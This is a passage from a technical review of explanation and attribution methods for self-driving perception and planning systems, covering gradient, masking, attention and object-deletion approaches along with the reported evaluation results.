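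A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to an input, so it can miss the input's contribution once the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, if a car is already braking as hard as it can, making the pedestrian slightly more visible wouldn't change the command, so a plain gradient would attribute none of the braking to the pedestrian.

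Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along a straight line to the real input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), as Shapley values do. The method needs the same access as the plain gradient and takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

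Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. Suppose a planner sets the car's speed to the lower of two limits, which are 1 metre per second for a queue ahead and 3 metres per second for a bend. Both limits are zero in the baseline. Integrated gradients attribute the whole speed to the queue limit, while Shapley values attribute half to each limit. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

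Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy a few reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove new versions from different axioms. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The user also has to choose the baseline. For classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input with a score near zero, but a driving network has no obvious equivalent. It outputs some steering angle even for a black image, and the scores explain the difference between that angle and the one being explained.

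Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works with the feature maps of a convolutional network, which are small grids that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. It averages the gradient of the output y over the Z cells of each map Aᵏ, then uses the averages as weights to combine the maps:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

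This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and requires access to the gradients and feature maps. The result is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks tested, so a distant pedestrian may share a cell with the lamp post beside her. The final ReLU removes regions that lower y, which makes sense for explaining why a network answered "dog". But if y is a steering angle, with left as negative and right as positive, the ReLU hides every region that shifted the angle to the left.

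### NVIDIA's steering network

Researchers were slow to apply gradient-based explanations to driving. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) found no notable application of them to end-to-end planners. NVIDIA's engineers wanted a saliency map they could watch in the car as it drove, and designed one that uses no gradients.

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, start from the idea that deeper layers of a network contain less irrelevant information but also less spatial detail. They average the feature maps in each layer, giving one grid Ā per layer. They then enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the one before it, multiply the two cell by cell, and repeat until they reach the image:

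$$M_L=\bar A_L,\qquad M_{\ell}=\bar A_{\ell}\odot \mathrm{enlarge}(M_{\ell+1})$$

A region stays bright only if it is active in every layer. The calculation took 2.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output's value backwards through the network.

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, mapped the image regions that most influenced PilotNet, a network that turns one front camera image into a steering command. The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without markings, the parked cars along the side. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the engineers knew, the training data contained no vehicles of that kind. They did not highlight a pedestrian crossing line, which has no bearing on steering.

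To check that these regions controlled the steering, the engineers selected all pixels above a brightness threshold, widened the selection by 30 pixels, and shifted it sideways while the rest of the image stayed in place. Over 200 images, the median steering command changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

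This was a real test of fidelity, and an early one for driving. It would be stronger with a comparison, such as shifting randomly chosen regions of the same size, because a selection widened by 30 pixels can cover a lot of the road. The method also uses only the convolutional layers and ignores the three later layers that calculate PilotNet's steering command from their output. Replacing those three layers so that the car steered the opposite way would not change the map.

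### Attention weights, and how many of them matter

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the explanation into the steering network. Their network divides the image into a grid of 10 by 20 locations, each with a feature vector x. A small learned function f scores each location, taking account of a memory h of earlier frames, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

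$$\alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp f(x_{t,i},h_{t-1})}{\sum_{j}\exp f(x_{t,j},h_{t-1})}$$

The network multiplies each feature vector by its attention weight before calculating the steering. Reading out these weights takes no extra computation, but it only works if the designers gave the network an attention layer. Adding the layer didn't make the steering noticeably less accurate. On recordings from the company Comma.ai, the average error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees for a similar network without it.

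A high attention weight means that the network passes information from a location to later layers, which may not use it. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. They therefore grouped the highlighted areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time in the camera image, and ran the network again. They kept a blob only if the steering prediction got worse without it. This test ruled out 62% of the blobs on the Comma.ai recordings and 58% on a set of highway recordings from a Hyundai research centre.

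However, their criterion defines "worse" as further from what the human driver did. If a shadow pulled the steering away from the human's angle, hiding it would improve the prediction, so the filter would discard the shadow as spurious even though it had affected the steering. An engineer investigating a steering error would be looking for that blob.

### Hiding random patches

RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, needs only the network's inputs and outputs. It multiplies the image I by N random masks M, runs the network f on each result, and gives pixel λ the average output over the masks that left it visible:

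$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\bigr]\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

RISE makes each mask by randomly switching the cells of a 7-by-7 grid on or off, enlarging the grid with soft edges to the size of the image, and shifting it by a random amount. Masking pixels independently would require far too many masks, and scattered missing pixels can make a network's output erratic.

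*Explaining by Removing* (2020) also describes the score as an average output. Irrelevant pixels therefore don't score zero, and only the differences between scores carry information. Suppose a network outputs 1 for "brake" whenever the pedestrian is visible and 0 otherwise, and half the masks hide her. Her pixels score 1, and all the others score about 0.5.

The drawback is that the model has to be run many times. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one classifier and 8,000 for another, and some of their maps were still noisy.

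| Method | Access it needs | Cost per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Weights, and a derivative at every step | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | The same, plus a baseline image | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and convolutional feature maps | One forward and a partial backward pass |
| VisualBackProp | Convolutional feature maps | Less than one forward pass |
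| Attention weights | A network with an attention layer | None beyond the normal run |
| RISE | Inputs and outputs only | Thousands of runs |

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced two scores that many later papers use to compare maps. For the deletion score, they blank out pixels from the most to the least important and plot the network's output against the share removed. If the map is right, the output drops sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For the insertion score, they start from a blurred image and restore the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. On a standard image classifier, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME.

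These scores are meant to leave out human judgement. A network might recognise a car partly by the road under it, and a map that showed this correctly would do badly if researchers checked it against a hand-drawn box around the car. But half-blanked images are strange inputs. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a classifier may mistake an oval patch restored on a plain background for a balloon. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found no experiment that could distinguish a bad map from a misbehaving network or an unnatural image. Filling the blanked areas with realistic background reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

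### Lidar

Gradients are harder to use on lidar because some detectors sort the points into grid cells in a step that has no derivative. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) adapts RISE instead. Its maps each explain a single detected object, so they can show why a car appeared in the planner's object list but not why the planner braked.

Their method, OccAM, removes random parts of the point cloud and runs the detector again. The score of point j for detection d is the average similarity S between d and the new detections D̃, over all the samples that kept the point (ωⱼ = 1):

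$$\psi_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[S(d,\tilde D)\mid \omega_j=1\bigr]$$

If the detector still finds an object of the same class that overlaps the original box, S is the detector's confidence multiplied by how well the new box matches the original in position, size and heading. If not, S is zero. OccAM removes points in 20-centimetre cubes, since removing single points would require far too many samples and would almost never hide a whole side of a car. It rotates and shifts the grid of cubes each time so that neighbouring points get separate scores.

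Distance is the main complication. If neighbouring laser beams are an angle α apart, they hit a surface facing the sensor at points r·tan α apart, where r is the distance to the surface. The number of points on a surface of a given size is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the distance. In the KITTI driving dataset, a car 10 metres away fills about four times as many cubes as one 50 metres away.

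If OccAM kept every cube with the same probability, the detector would nearly always find the close car and hardly ever the distant one. Both cases are useless, because a point's score depends on the detection sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. OccAM therefore keeps a cube at distance r with probability

$$P(r)=\frac{\lambda}{\rho(r)}$$

where ρ(r) is the average share of occupied cubes at that distance and λ sets the overall level. Schinagl and colleagues chose λ so that 15% of the cubes survive at 25 metres. Closer in, fewer survive, and further out more do. The average similarity then stays almost constant with distance, and one set of samples can explain every object in the scene. With 3,000 samples this takes about 50 seconds for PointPillars, a widely used detector.

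The maps showed that PointPillars relies heavily on licence plates, which reflect laser light strongly. It mistook a trailer for a car, apparently because of the trailer's plate. When Schinagl and colleagues trained the detector without reflectivity values, the emphasis moved to the edges of the car. The outline of the head and shoulders mattered most for detecting pedestrians.

They tested the maps by deleting points inside the detected boxes. Removing the highest-scoring points first worsened detections faster than random deletion did, and removing the lowest-scoring points first worsened them more slowly. Some detections survived even with every point in the box gone. In those cases, the maps highlighted gaps in the lidar returns from the ground around the box. The detector was using the car's surroundings, which a person would not have guessed from looking at the car's points.

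### Movement or shape?

OccAM explains one scan at a time. But a car may brake for a pedestrian because of her shape or because she is walking towards the road, and a map that highlights her doesn't show which. *Kinematic Causal Attribution* (Wang, 2026) presents a method that separates these two reasons for sequences of point clouds.

The method tracks a region, such as an arm, through the sequence and runs the model on four versions of it. In the original, with output φ, the arm has its shape and its movement. In the frozen version (φ_F), the arm's points from the starting frame appear in every frame, so it keeps its shape but stays still. In another version (φ_P), all the arm's points collapse into a single spot that still follows the arm's path. In the last (φ₀), that spot stays still. The credit for motion and for shape is then

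$$S_{\text{motion}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(\varphi-\varphi_F)+(\varphi_P-\varphi_0)\bigr],\qquad S_{\text{shape}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(\varphi-\varphi_P)+(\varphi_F-\varphi_0)\bigr]$$

These are Shapley values for a two-player game, calculated the same way as the shares for the bin and the box. Replacing whole sets of points also avoids the need to match individual points between frames. Such matching isn't possible with real sensors because they sample the surface anew in each frame.

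Wang tested the method on recordings of people performing actions such as waving and kicking, not on driving. To check the split, he trained models on two artificial tasks, one where the classes differed only in the speed of the right arm and one where they differed only in its thickness. Motion should get more of the arm's credit in the speed task, and it did for all three types of network. Its share was 83%, 86% and 92% in the speed task, compared with 60%, 30% and 61% in the thickness task. The 60% and 61% may mean that those two thickness models do respond to movement, though freezing an arm also changes its pose. For the first type of network, training on the speed task succeeded in only three of six attempts.

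The same paper gives a rare comparison of all three families on one network, using deletion scores over 287 clips. Wang's method scored 0.179, integrated gradients 0.282, raw attention weights 0.542, a version of Grad-CAM 0.713 and OccAM 0.853, while random deletion scored 0.916. OccAM's poor result is weak evidence about how it performs on lidar detectors, because this network classifies whole clips and its output barely changes when scattered points are missing. The attention result agrees with Kim and Canny's findings from road driving.

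Wang's method takes 0.5 to 2.3 seconds per clip, depending on the variant. A distant pedestrian may produce only a few dozen lidar points, and nobody has yet shown that the region tracking works on so few.

### Six cameras and a whole trajectory

Much of this work explains a class label, a detected box or a steering angle. Yang and colleagues instead explain the complete trajectory produced by planners that use six cameras. They studied three published planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on the validation split of nuScenes, a public dataset of driving recordings.

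They divide all six images into superpixels and treat these as one pool V, so a patch of the rear view competes directly with a patch of the front view. If ŷ is the original trajectory and ŷ(S) the one the planner produces when it sees only the regions in S, the sufficiency and necessity scores are

$$F_{\text{suf}}(S)=-\lVert\hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert_2,\qquad F_{\text{nec}}(S)=\lVert\hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert_2$$

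The total score F is a weighted sum of the two. The method then ranks the regions greedily, at each step adding the region that raises F the most given those already added. Each region's attribution is the amount F rose when that region was added.

Greedy ranking is slow because it tests every remaining region at each step. For 100 regions, it takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 evaluations. Yang and colleagues therefore merge neighbouring regions into groups, rank the groups, and then rank the regions within each group. While they rank the regions in one group, all higher-ranked groups stay in the selected set. With ten groups of ten, this takes 55 evaluations to rank the groups and 55 within each group, or 605 in total. However, this method can rank an important region too low if the rest of its group is unimportant.

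They compared the method with RISE and with EAGLE, which performs the greedy ranking without the shortcut, on 1,000 samples:

| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| | Coarse-to-fine | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
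| | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| | Coarse-to-fine | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
| | Coarse-to-fine | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

Yang and colleagues write that their method consistently beats RISE by a wide margin and trails EAGLE by a narrow one. That holds for deletion, but on UniAD its insertion score is closer to RISE's than to EAGLE's. The comparison also favours the greedy methods, because they search for the order that keeps F high at every step. This is nearly the same as optimising the insertion and deletion curves, which RISE doesn't do.

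The method is about four to five times as fast as EAGLE. One explanation still takes three minutes for GenAD and 21 minutes for UniAD, so engineers can use it only after a drive.

### Can the map predict a bad plan?

Yang and colleagues then asked whether the pattern of attribution reveals when a plan is likely to be bad. They suspected that a planner relying on a small part of its view would be fragile, and summarised each map in three numbers. With p as the share of the total attribution at each pixel, the entropy

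$$H=-\sum p\log p$$

is low when a few pixels hold most of it. The spatial variance measures how widely the attribution spreads within each image. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the cameras share it, from 0 for equal shares to 5/6 when one of the six has everything.

They fitted simple statistical models to predict from these numbers the ADE between the plan and the human driver's route, and whether the planned path would overlap any recorded obstacle. For collisions, the AUROC was about 0.77 for all three planners, meaning that a randomly chosen colliding plan had about a 77% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen collision-free one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The rank correlation with ADE was weak, at about 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation in rank.

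Entropy was the best single predictor for BridgeAD and UniAD, and spatial variance was the best for GenAD. The published figures have their signs aligned so that higher always means riskier, so they show that the pattern of attribution is related to risk, but they don't show whether more concentrated attribution means higher risk, as the theory predicts.

A busy street could produce both unusual maps and bad plans, so Yang and colleagues tested how well features of the scene predict collisions. The number of visible objects, their spread within the images and their distribution over the cameras gave an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64. Ten further measures, including the car's speed and the number of approaching vehicles, gave about 0.70 for BridgeAD and 0.69 for UniAD, but below chance for GenAD. Adding the attribution numbers raised the BridgeAD and UniAD results to about 0.80 and 0.79, so the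 maps contain information that the scene measures don't.

UniAD was an exception for trajectory error (ADE). The car's speed alone had a correlation of 0.40 with UniAD's ADE, compared with 0.30 for the three attribution numbers together. Combining the attribution numbers with all ten measures gave a correlation of 0.48. Other researchers have criticised nuScenes tests because a planner can do well by extrapolating the car's current motion. A map over camera pixels can't show whether a planner does this, because it divides credit only among the pixels and gives none to the speed reading.

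The predictions also worked on new scenes. When Yang and colleagues fitted the models on 80% of the scenes and tested them on the rest, the AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.78. Flagging the riskiest tenth of the samples caught 40 to 42% of the tenth with the largest trajectory errors, four times as many as random flagging, though about six in ten flags were false alarms. When they used RISE maps instead of their own, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.73, which suggests that the signal doesn't depend on their method, but that better maps strengthen it.

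All of these tests were open loop. On the road, the planner would have replanned several times before reaching a predicted collision, and the other driver might have braked. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the AUROC as proof of safety. Even the held-out scenes come from the same dataset, so the result may not hold for other cameras or cities.

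## How can influence be followed through separate perception and planning modules?

A pixel map of a whole driving stack treats everything between the camera and the brake as one function. With a modular stack, an engineer can also examine the list of detected objects, or the rules the planner applies and the cost terms it sums. When a car brakes at a crossing, the explanation could be a patch of pixels, the pedestrian on the left, or the crossing rule, and all three can be true at once.

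| Level | What an explanation can show | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Which pixels or lidar points support a detection | Whether the planner made any use of the detected object |
| Object list | Which object changed the plan | Why the detector reported the object |
| Planner's rules or costs | Which rule or cost term decided the action | Whether the objects that triggered the rule were real |

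### Where the chain rule breaks

Calculus has a standard way of following influence through a series of functions. Let xᵢ be a pixel value, oₖ the numbers in the object list (positions, sizes, speeds) and a the action, such as the planned speed. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}=\sum_k\frac{\partial a}{\partial o_k}\,\frac{\partial o_k}{\partial x_i}$$

Here ∂oₖ/∂xᵢ is how much the pixel changes an entry in the list, and ∂a/∂oₖ is how much that entry changes the action.

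The formula works only if every step is smooth, and the steps in driving software often aren't. A detector reports an object only if its confidence score clears a threshold. A tracker matches each new detection to a known object or starts tracking a new object, and it carries over information from earlier frames, which the formula leaves out. Many planners also switch between separate options. In the Autoware example, the car stops whether the pedestrian is six or eight seconds from the meeting point, so the derivative of that decision with respect to her arrival time is zero, even though the decision depends on her arrival time.

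Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.55 and the threshold is 0.50. Brightening one pixel might raise the score to 0.551. The pedestrian stays on the list and the car brakes as before, so the gradient through the threshold is zero for every pixel. But masking the patch of the image that shows her legs lowers the score to 0.48, so she drops off the list and the car no longer brakes.

A gradient map of the whole stack might still not be blank, because small pixel changes can shift the pedestrian's estimated position, and the planner may respond to that shift. The map would then highlight the pixels that move her bounding box by a centimetre but omit those that keep her on the list of detected objects.

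Masking one patch at a time can still miss redundant causes, like the red light and the pedestrian. If the pedestrian's head and bag each add 0.03 to the score, masking either one leaves 0.52 and the vehicle still brakes, while masking both leaves 0.49 and it doesn't. Even masking her legs may have no effect if only one frame is masked, because a tracker can keep an object for a while after the detector loses it.

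Explaining each link separately is often easier. The raw score does respond to small changes, so an engineer can compare each patch's effect on it with the margin of 0.05, then delete the pedestrian from the list and run the planner again. However, the two results don't combine into one number per pixel.

### Which sensor found the object?

When an object is missing from the list, an engineer may want to know which sensor missed it. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recordings and noted which found each labelled object. Of 187,544 objects in the nuScenes validation recordings, both detectors found 37.8%, only lidar found 22.4%, only the camera found 8.6%, and neither found 31.2%.

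The share of objects that only the camera detector found varied greatly by type. It was 16.8% for traffic cones but only 2.9% for trucks. These camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 metres, a range that designers of combined detectors usually leave to lidar.

Cao and colleagues then fitted a model that predicts from an object's properties which detectors will find it, and computed Shapley values separately for four distance zones. The number of lidar points on the object mattered most within 10 metres, its category at 10 to 30 metres, its size at 30 to 50 metres, and its distance beyond 50 metres. The model recognised camera-only cases poorly, with an F1 score of 0.45, where 1 is perfect.

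These are general patterns for two detectors running separately. They don't show how a detector that combines both sensors weighted each one in a particular frame, or whether the planner needed the object. A missed traffic cone may not be traceable to a single sensor, since the most common outcome for cones was that both detectors missed them (38.7%).

### Deleting one object from the list

Deleting an object from the list, like deleting an obstacle from a costmap, usually leaves the kind of input the planner normally receives. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) used such deletions in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* to rate how much each object matters for driving, though their main aim was to score detectors by how detection errors affect a plan.

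They trained a neural planner on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. It takes a map and the last two seconds of detected objects. For each quarter-second of roughly the next four seconds, it outputs the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre cell of a grid. The planning KL-divergence (PKL) compares these probabilities p for the true objects o* with those for the output A(s) of a detector:

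$$\mathrm{PKL}(A)=\sum_{0<\Delta\le T}D_{KL}\bigl(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s))\bigr),\qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The score is zero if the detector is perfect. Philion and colleagues rate a single object by leaving it out of an otherwise perfect list.

A simplified planner might assign probabilities to only two positions, stopped at the crossing and beyond it. With all objects present, these are 90% and 10%. If deleting the pedestrian swaps the two probabilities, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. If deleting a parked van changes them to 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.002. Unlike the ADE between two trajectories, the divergence also reflects changes in how likely each option is.

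The objects with high scores looked sensible and weren't always the closest ones. Philion and colleagues also placed phantom objects all around the car and found that the most harmful positions were mostly on its likely path. In a survey, they showed online workers pairs of detection errors that PKL and the standard nuScenes score ranked in opposite orders of danger. Of 730 answers, 79% matched PKL's ranking. This is weak evidence of plausibility, since some comments suggested that the workers hadn't understood the task.

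The bigger limitation is that this planner isn't the one in any particular car. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) cautions that scores of this type depend on the planner and are comparable only when they come from the same one. To explain why a given car braked, an engineer has to delete the object from that car's list and rerun its planner.

### Can attention replace deletion?

Deletion requires an extra run of the planner for every object. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to rank objects in a single run. Its planner is built on a transformer, a type of network that uses attention weights to pass information between its inputs. Each vehicle and each segment of the route is a separate input. A vehicle's relevance is the sum of its attention weights over all layers.

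In a test of the rankings, a rule-based driver in the CARLA simulator could see only the vehicle that PlanT ranked highest at each moment, and it still achieved 96.8% of its normal driving score. It achieved 82.8% when deletion on a different planner, PlanCNN, chose the vehicle, and 29.1% when it saw only the nearest one. Because attention and deletion ran on different planners, these figures don't show that attention is the better method. They do show that PlanT's attention picks out vehicles that the rule-based driver needs, but PlanT's own plan may depend on others.

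An object ranking also leaves out errors made earlier, in the perception module. PlanT's driving score was 81.4 with perfect object data and 57.7 with a real perception module, which also had a narrower view.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compared attention directly with deletion on the newer PlanT 2.0, in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They deleted each object in turn and measured the change in planned speed, Δv, and the ADE between the old and new paths. The relevance of the object is

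$$R=\max\left(\frac{\Delta v}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\mathrm{ADE}}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

and the object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. The two divisors are noise floors. Listing the same objects in a different order also changes PlanT 2.0's output, and 99% of those changes were smaller than 2.0 metres per second and 1.5 metres.

They tried three ways of combining the attention weights. Adding them up, as in the original PlanT, found the largest share of the relevant objects:

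| Road | Relevant objects found, if the scene has one | Relevant objects found, if it has two | Flagged objects that were relevant, if attention flags one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The last column uses a stricter cut-off than the others, so no single setting achieves all these figures. When the scene had two relevant objects, attention found about half of them, as it would if it nearly always found only one of the two. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect the training data are responsible. PlanT 2.0 learned from a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the vehicle ahead, and the model's attention favours that vehicle even when deleting it changes nothing.

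Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, though, because the test counts an object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second as irrelevant if that effect is below the noise floor, as it is here. The test also misses redundant causes, such as two pedestrians who each block the road. Still, deleting objects, in pairs where necessary, is a better way for an engineer to find out what a plan depended on.

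### Objects that shouldn't matter

Deletion can also point to objects that nobody would have named. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people review each of many recorded Waymo drives and mark every road user that influenced the car. Road users marked by at least one person counted as causal, and on average these were only 13% of all road users.

The researchers then deleted all the others and ran models that forecast the car's path. Each model predicts six paths, and its error is the ADE between the best of these and the path the car took. If the labels are right, the deletions shouldn't affect the forecast, but the error changed by 0.07 to 0.23 metres on average, or 25 to 38% of its original size. The error changed little in most scenes, but it changed by more than a metre in a few, and by up to eight metres in some. It often went down, so the results show that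 the models are sensitive to these road users, but not that they need them to forecast accurately.

Averaged over the models, deleting the causal road users changed the error by 0.145 metres and deleting an equal number of non-causal ones changed it by 0.051 metres, so the models do distinguish between the two groups. But deleting all the non-causal road users, who are far more numerous, changed the error by 0.131 metres, nearly as much as deleting the causal ones.

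Roelofs and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The models may have learned chance correlations, for example with the number of cars in a distant car park. They may infer where the road runs from other vehicles instead of from the map. Or the training data may have included too few nearly empty scenes. If a model infers the road's path from a row of parked cars, an explanation based on those cars is faithful, even if it seems odd. If nearly empty scenes are the problem, much of the effect comes from deleting so many objects at once, and deleting a single object would be a fairer test. Randomly dropping stationary road users during training reduced one model's average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, which is consistent with all of these possible reasons.

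### Driving commentary from logs

Sometimes only a record of what the vehicle perceived and did is available, without a controller to rerun. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, built an explainer from such records. They asked a driving instructor to think aloud while driving a sensor-equipped car through London, and found that he usually said what he saw and then what he planned to do. The sentences their system produces follow the same order.

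The system's input is a short table for each video frame, listing the traffic light, the most influential road user in each of three lanes, and the car's next planned action. From this table, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) predicts whether the car is stopping, moving, or changing lane to the left or right. The system selects a tree that voted for the winning action and collects the conditions on the path to that prediction. It then keeps only the most important conditions, using Tree SHAP, a fast way to compute Shapley values for trees. One explanation it produced was "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops", where "ego" is the car. For a counterfactual, the system looks for a nearby branch that leads to a different action and reports what would have to change.

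The forest learned from 80% of 2,755 frames and predicted the action correctly in 75% of the rest. Twenty licensed drivers rated explanations for twelve short clips. On average, 14 drivers rated the explanations for stops as correct, but only about two rated those for lane changes to the right as correct.

This system predicts the car's actions and gives reasons for its own predictions, which may not match the driver's reasons. In one example, the car changed lane to the right, but the forest predicted that it would drive straight on and cited a green light as the reason. Human annotators also did much of the explaining in advance by choosing the most influential road user in each lane. The planned action in the table is what the car did some frames later, so the forest's input partly reveals the action it is meant to predict. In another example, the system explained a move to the left lane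 by the car's next goal of moving to the right lane.

Even the 75% may be too high. The researchers split the frames at random, so frames from the same stop may have ended up in both the training and the test data. With a real controller, an engineer could test the forest better by changing one logged object, rerunning the controller, and checking whether the forest predicts the new action. A forest that passed this test in many situations would be a useful surrogate model.

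### Reasons from inside the planner

If the planner is available, its calculations may show why it chose an action. *Towards Explainability in Modular Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2022) points out that people design the objectives of conventional planners, such as keeping away from obstacles or limiting sideways acceleration. Suppose braking has a penalty of 5 points for lost progress and 2 for discomfort, while driving on has a penalty of 40 for collision risk. The planner brakes because the collision penalty makes driving on 33 points worse. This explanation is exact and needs no perturbation, though the obstacle could still be a detector's mistake.

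Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017), in *WHY*, turned such calculations into sentences for an indoor robot. The robot's controller consists of small procedures called Advisors. Some are strict rules that can force or veto an action, such as a ban on moves that end too close to a wall. The others give each remaining action a score from 0 to 10, and the robot takes the action with the highest total. To measure how strongly Advisor i favours action k, WHY compares its score c with the mean and standard deviation of the scores it gave to all the actions:

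$$t_{ik}=\frac{c_{ik}-\bar c_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The paper works through an example with four Advisors and four actions:

| Advisor's aim | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | t for action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| Keep away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Use well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
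| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

The robot chooses action 4, a long move forward. WHY leaves out Advisors with a t between −0.75 and 0.75, so the robot's explanation gives getting close to the target as its reason and the familiar surroundings as a drawback.

This selection can mislead even with full access to the controller. Without the Advisor that keeps the robot away from obstacles, actions 3 and 4 would tie at 12 points and the robot would choose between them at random. The sentence omits this Advisor even though it helped decide the outcome.

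WHY's statements about confidence have a similar problem. WHY has the robot say that its reasons conflict when the total score is close to half the maximum, as it is here with 22 out of 40. Four Advisors that each gave the action 5.5 points would produce the same statement, even though they agree completely.

WHY took about 2.5 milliseconds per explanation across 107,902 simulated decisions. Korpan and colleagues described the cut-offs for its phrases as ad hoc, and they had not yet tested its sentences on people.

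A learned planner does not produce votes that can be inspected. In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion planner, which produces a trajectory by removing random noise step by step, with penalties for breaking any of six rules. The rules covered collisions, lane boundaries, the speed limit, the car's physical limits, comfort and progress. In their hardest simulated test, the collision score rose from 87.0 to 92.1, compared with 88.4 after similar extra training without the rules, so the rules did change the planner's behaviour overall.

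To explain a single plan X, they calculate how steeply each rule's penalty Jᵢ changes as the D numbers that make up the trajectory change:

$$g_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert\nabla_X J_i\rVert^2}$$

They call this the rule's pressure on the plan. Calculating it exactly takes 63 milliseconds, so they trained a small extra network, the attribution head, to estimate it in 8. After rescaling, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 to 0.57 with the exact values, and the top rule was the same in about 71% of cases. The estimates' correlation with the matching risks over the next few seconds of driving was only about 0.2, but it fell to almost zero when the researchers shuffled the estimates in time.

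The pressure measures how a rule would change the finished plan, not how the rule shaped it. If the planner has already steered well clear of a cyclist, the collision penalty is close to zero and nearly flat, so the collision rule gets almost no pressure even if it caused the detour. High pressure is more a sign that the plan breaks a rule or comes close to breaking it. Ye and colleagues leave intervention tests to future work. One such test would be to retrain the planner without the collision rule and see whether it still makes the detour.

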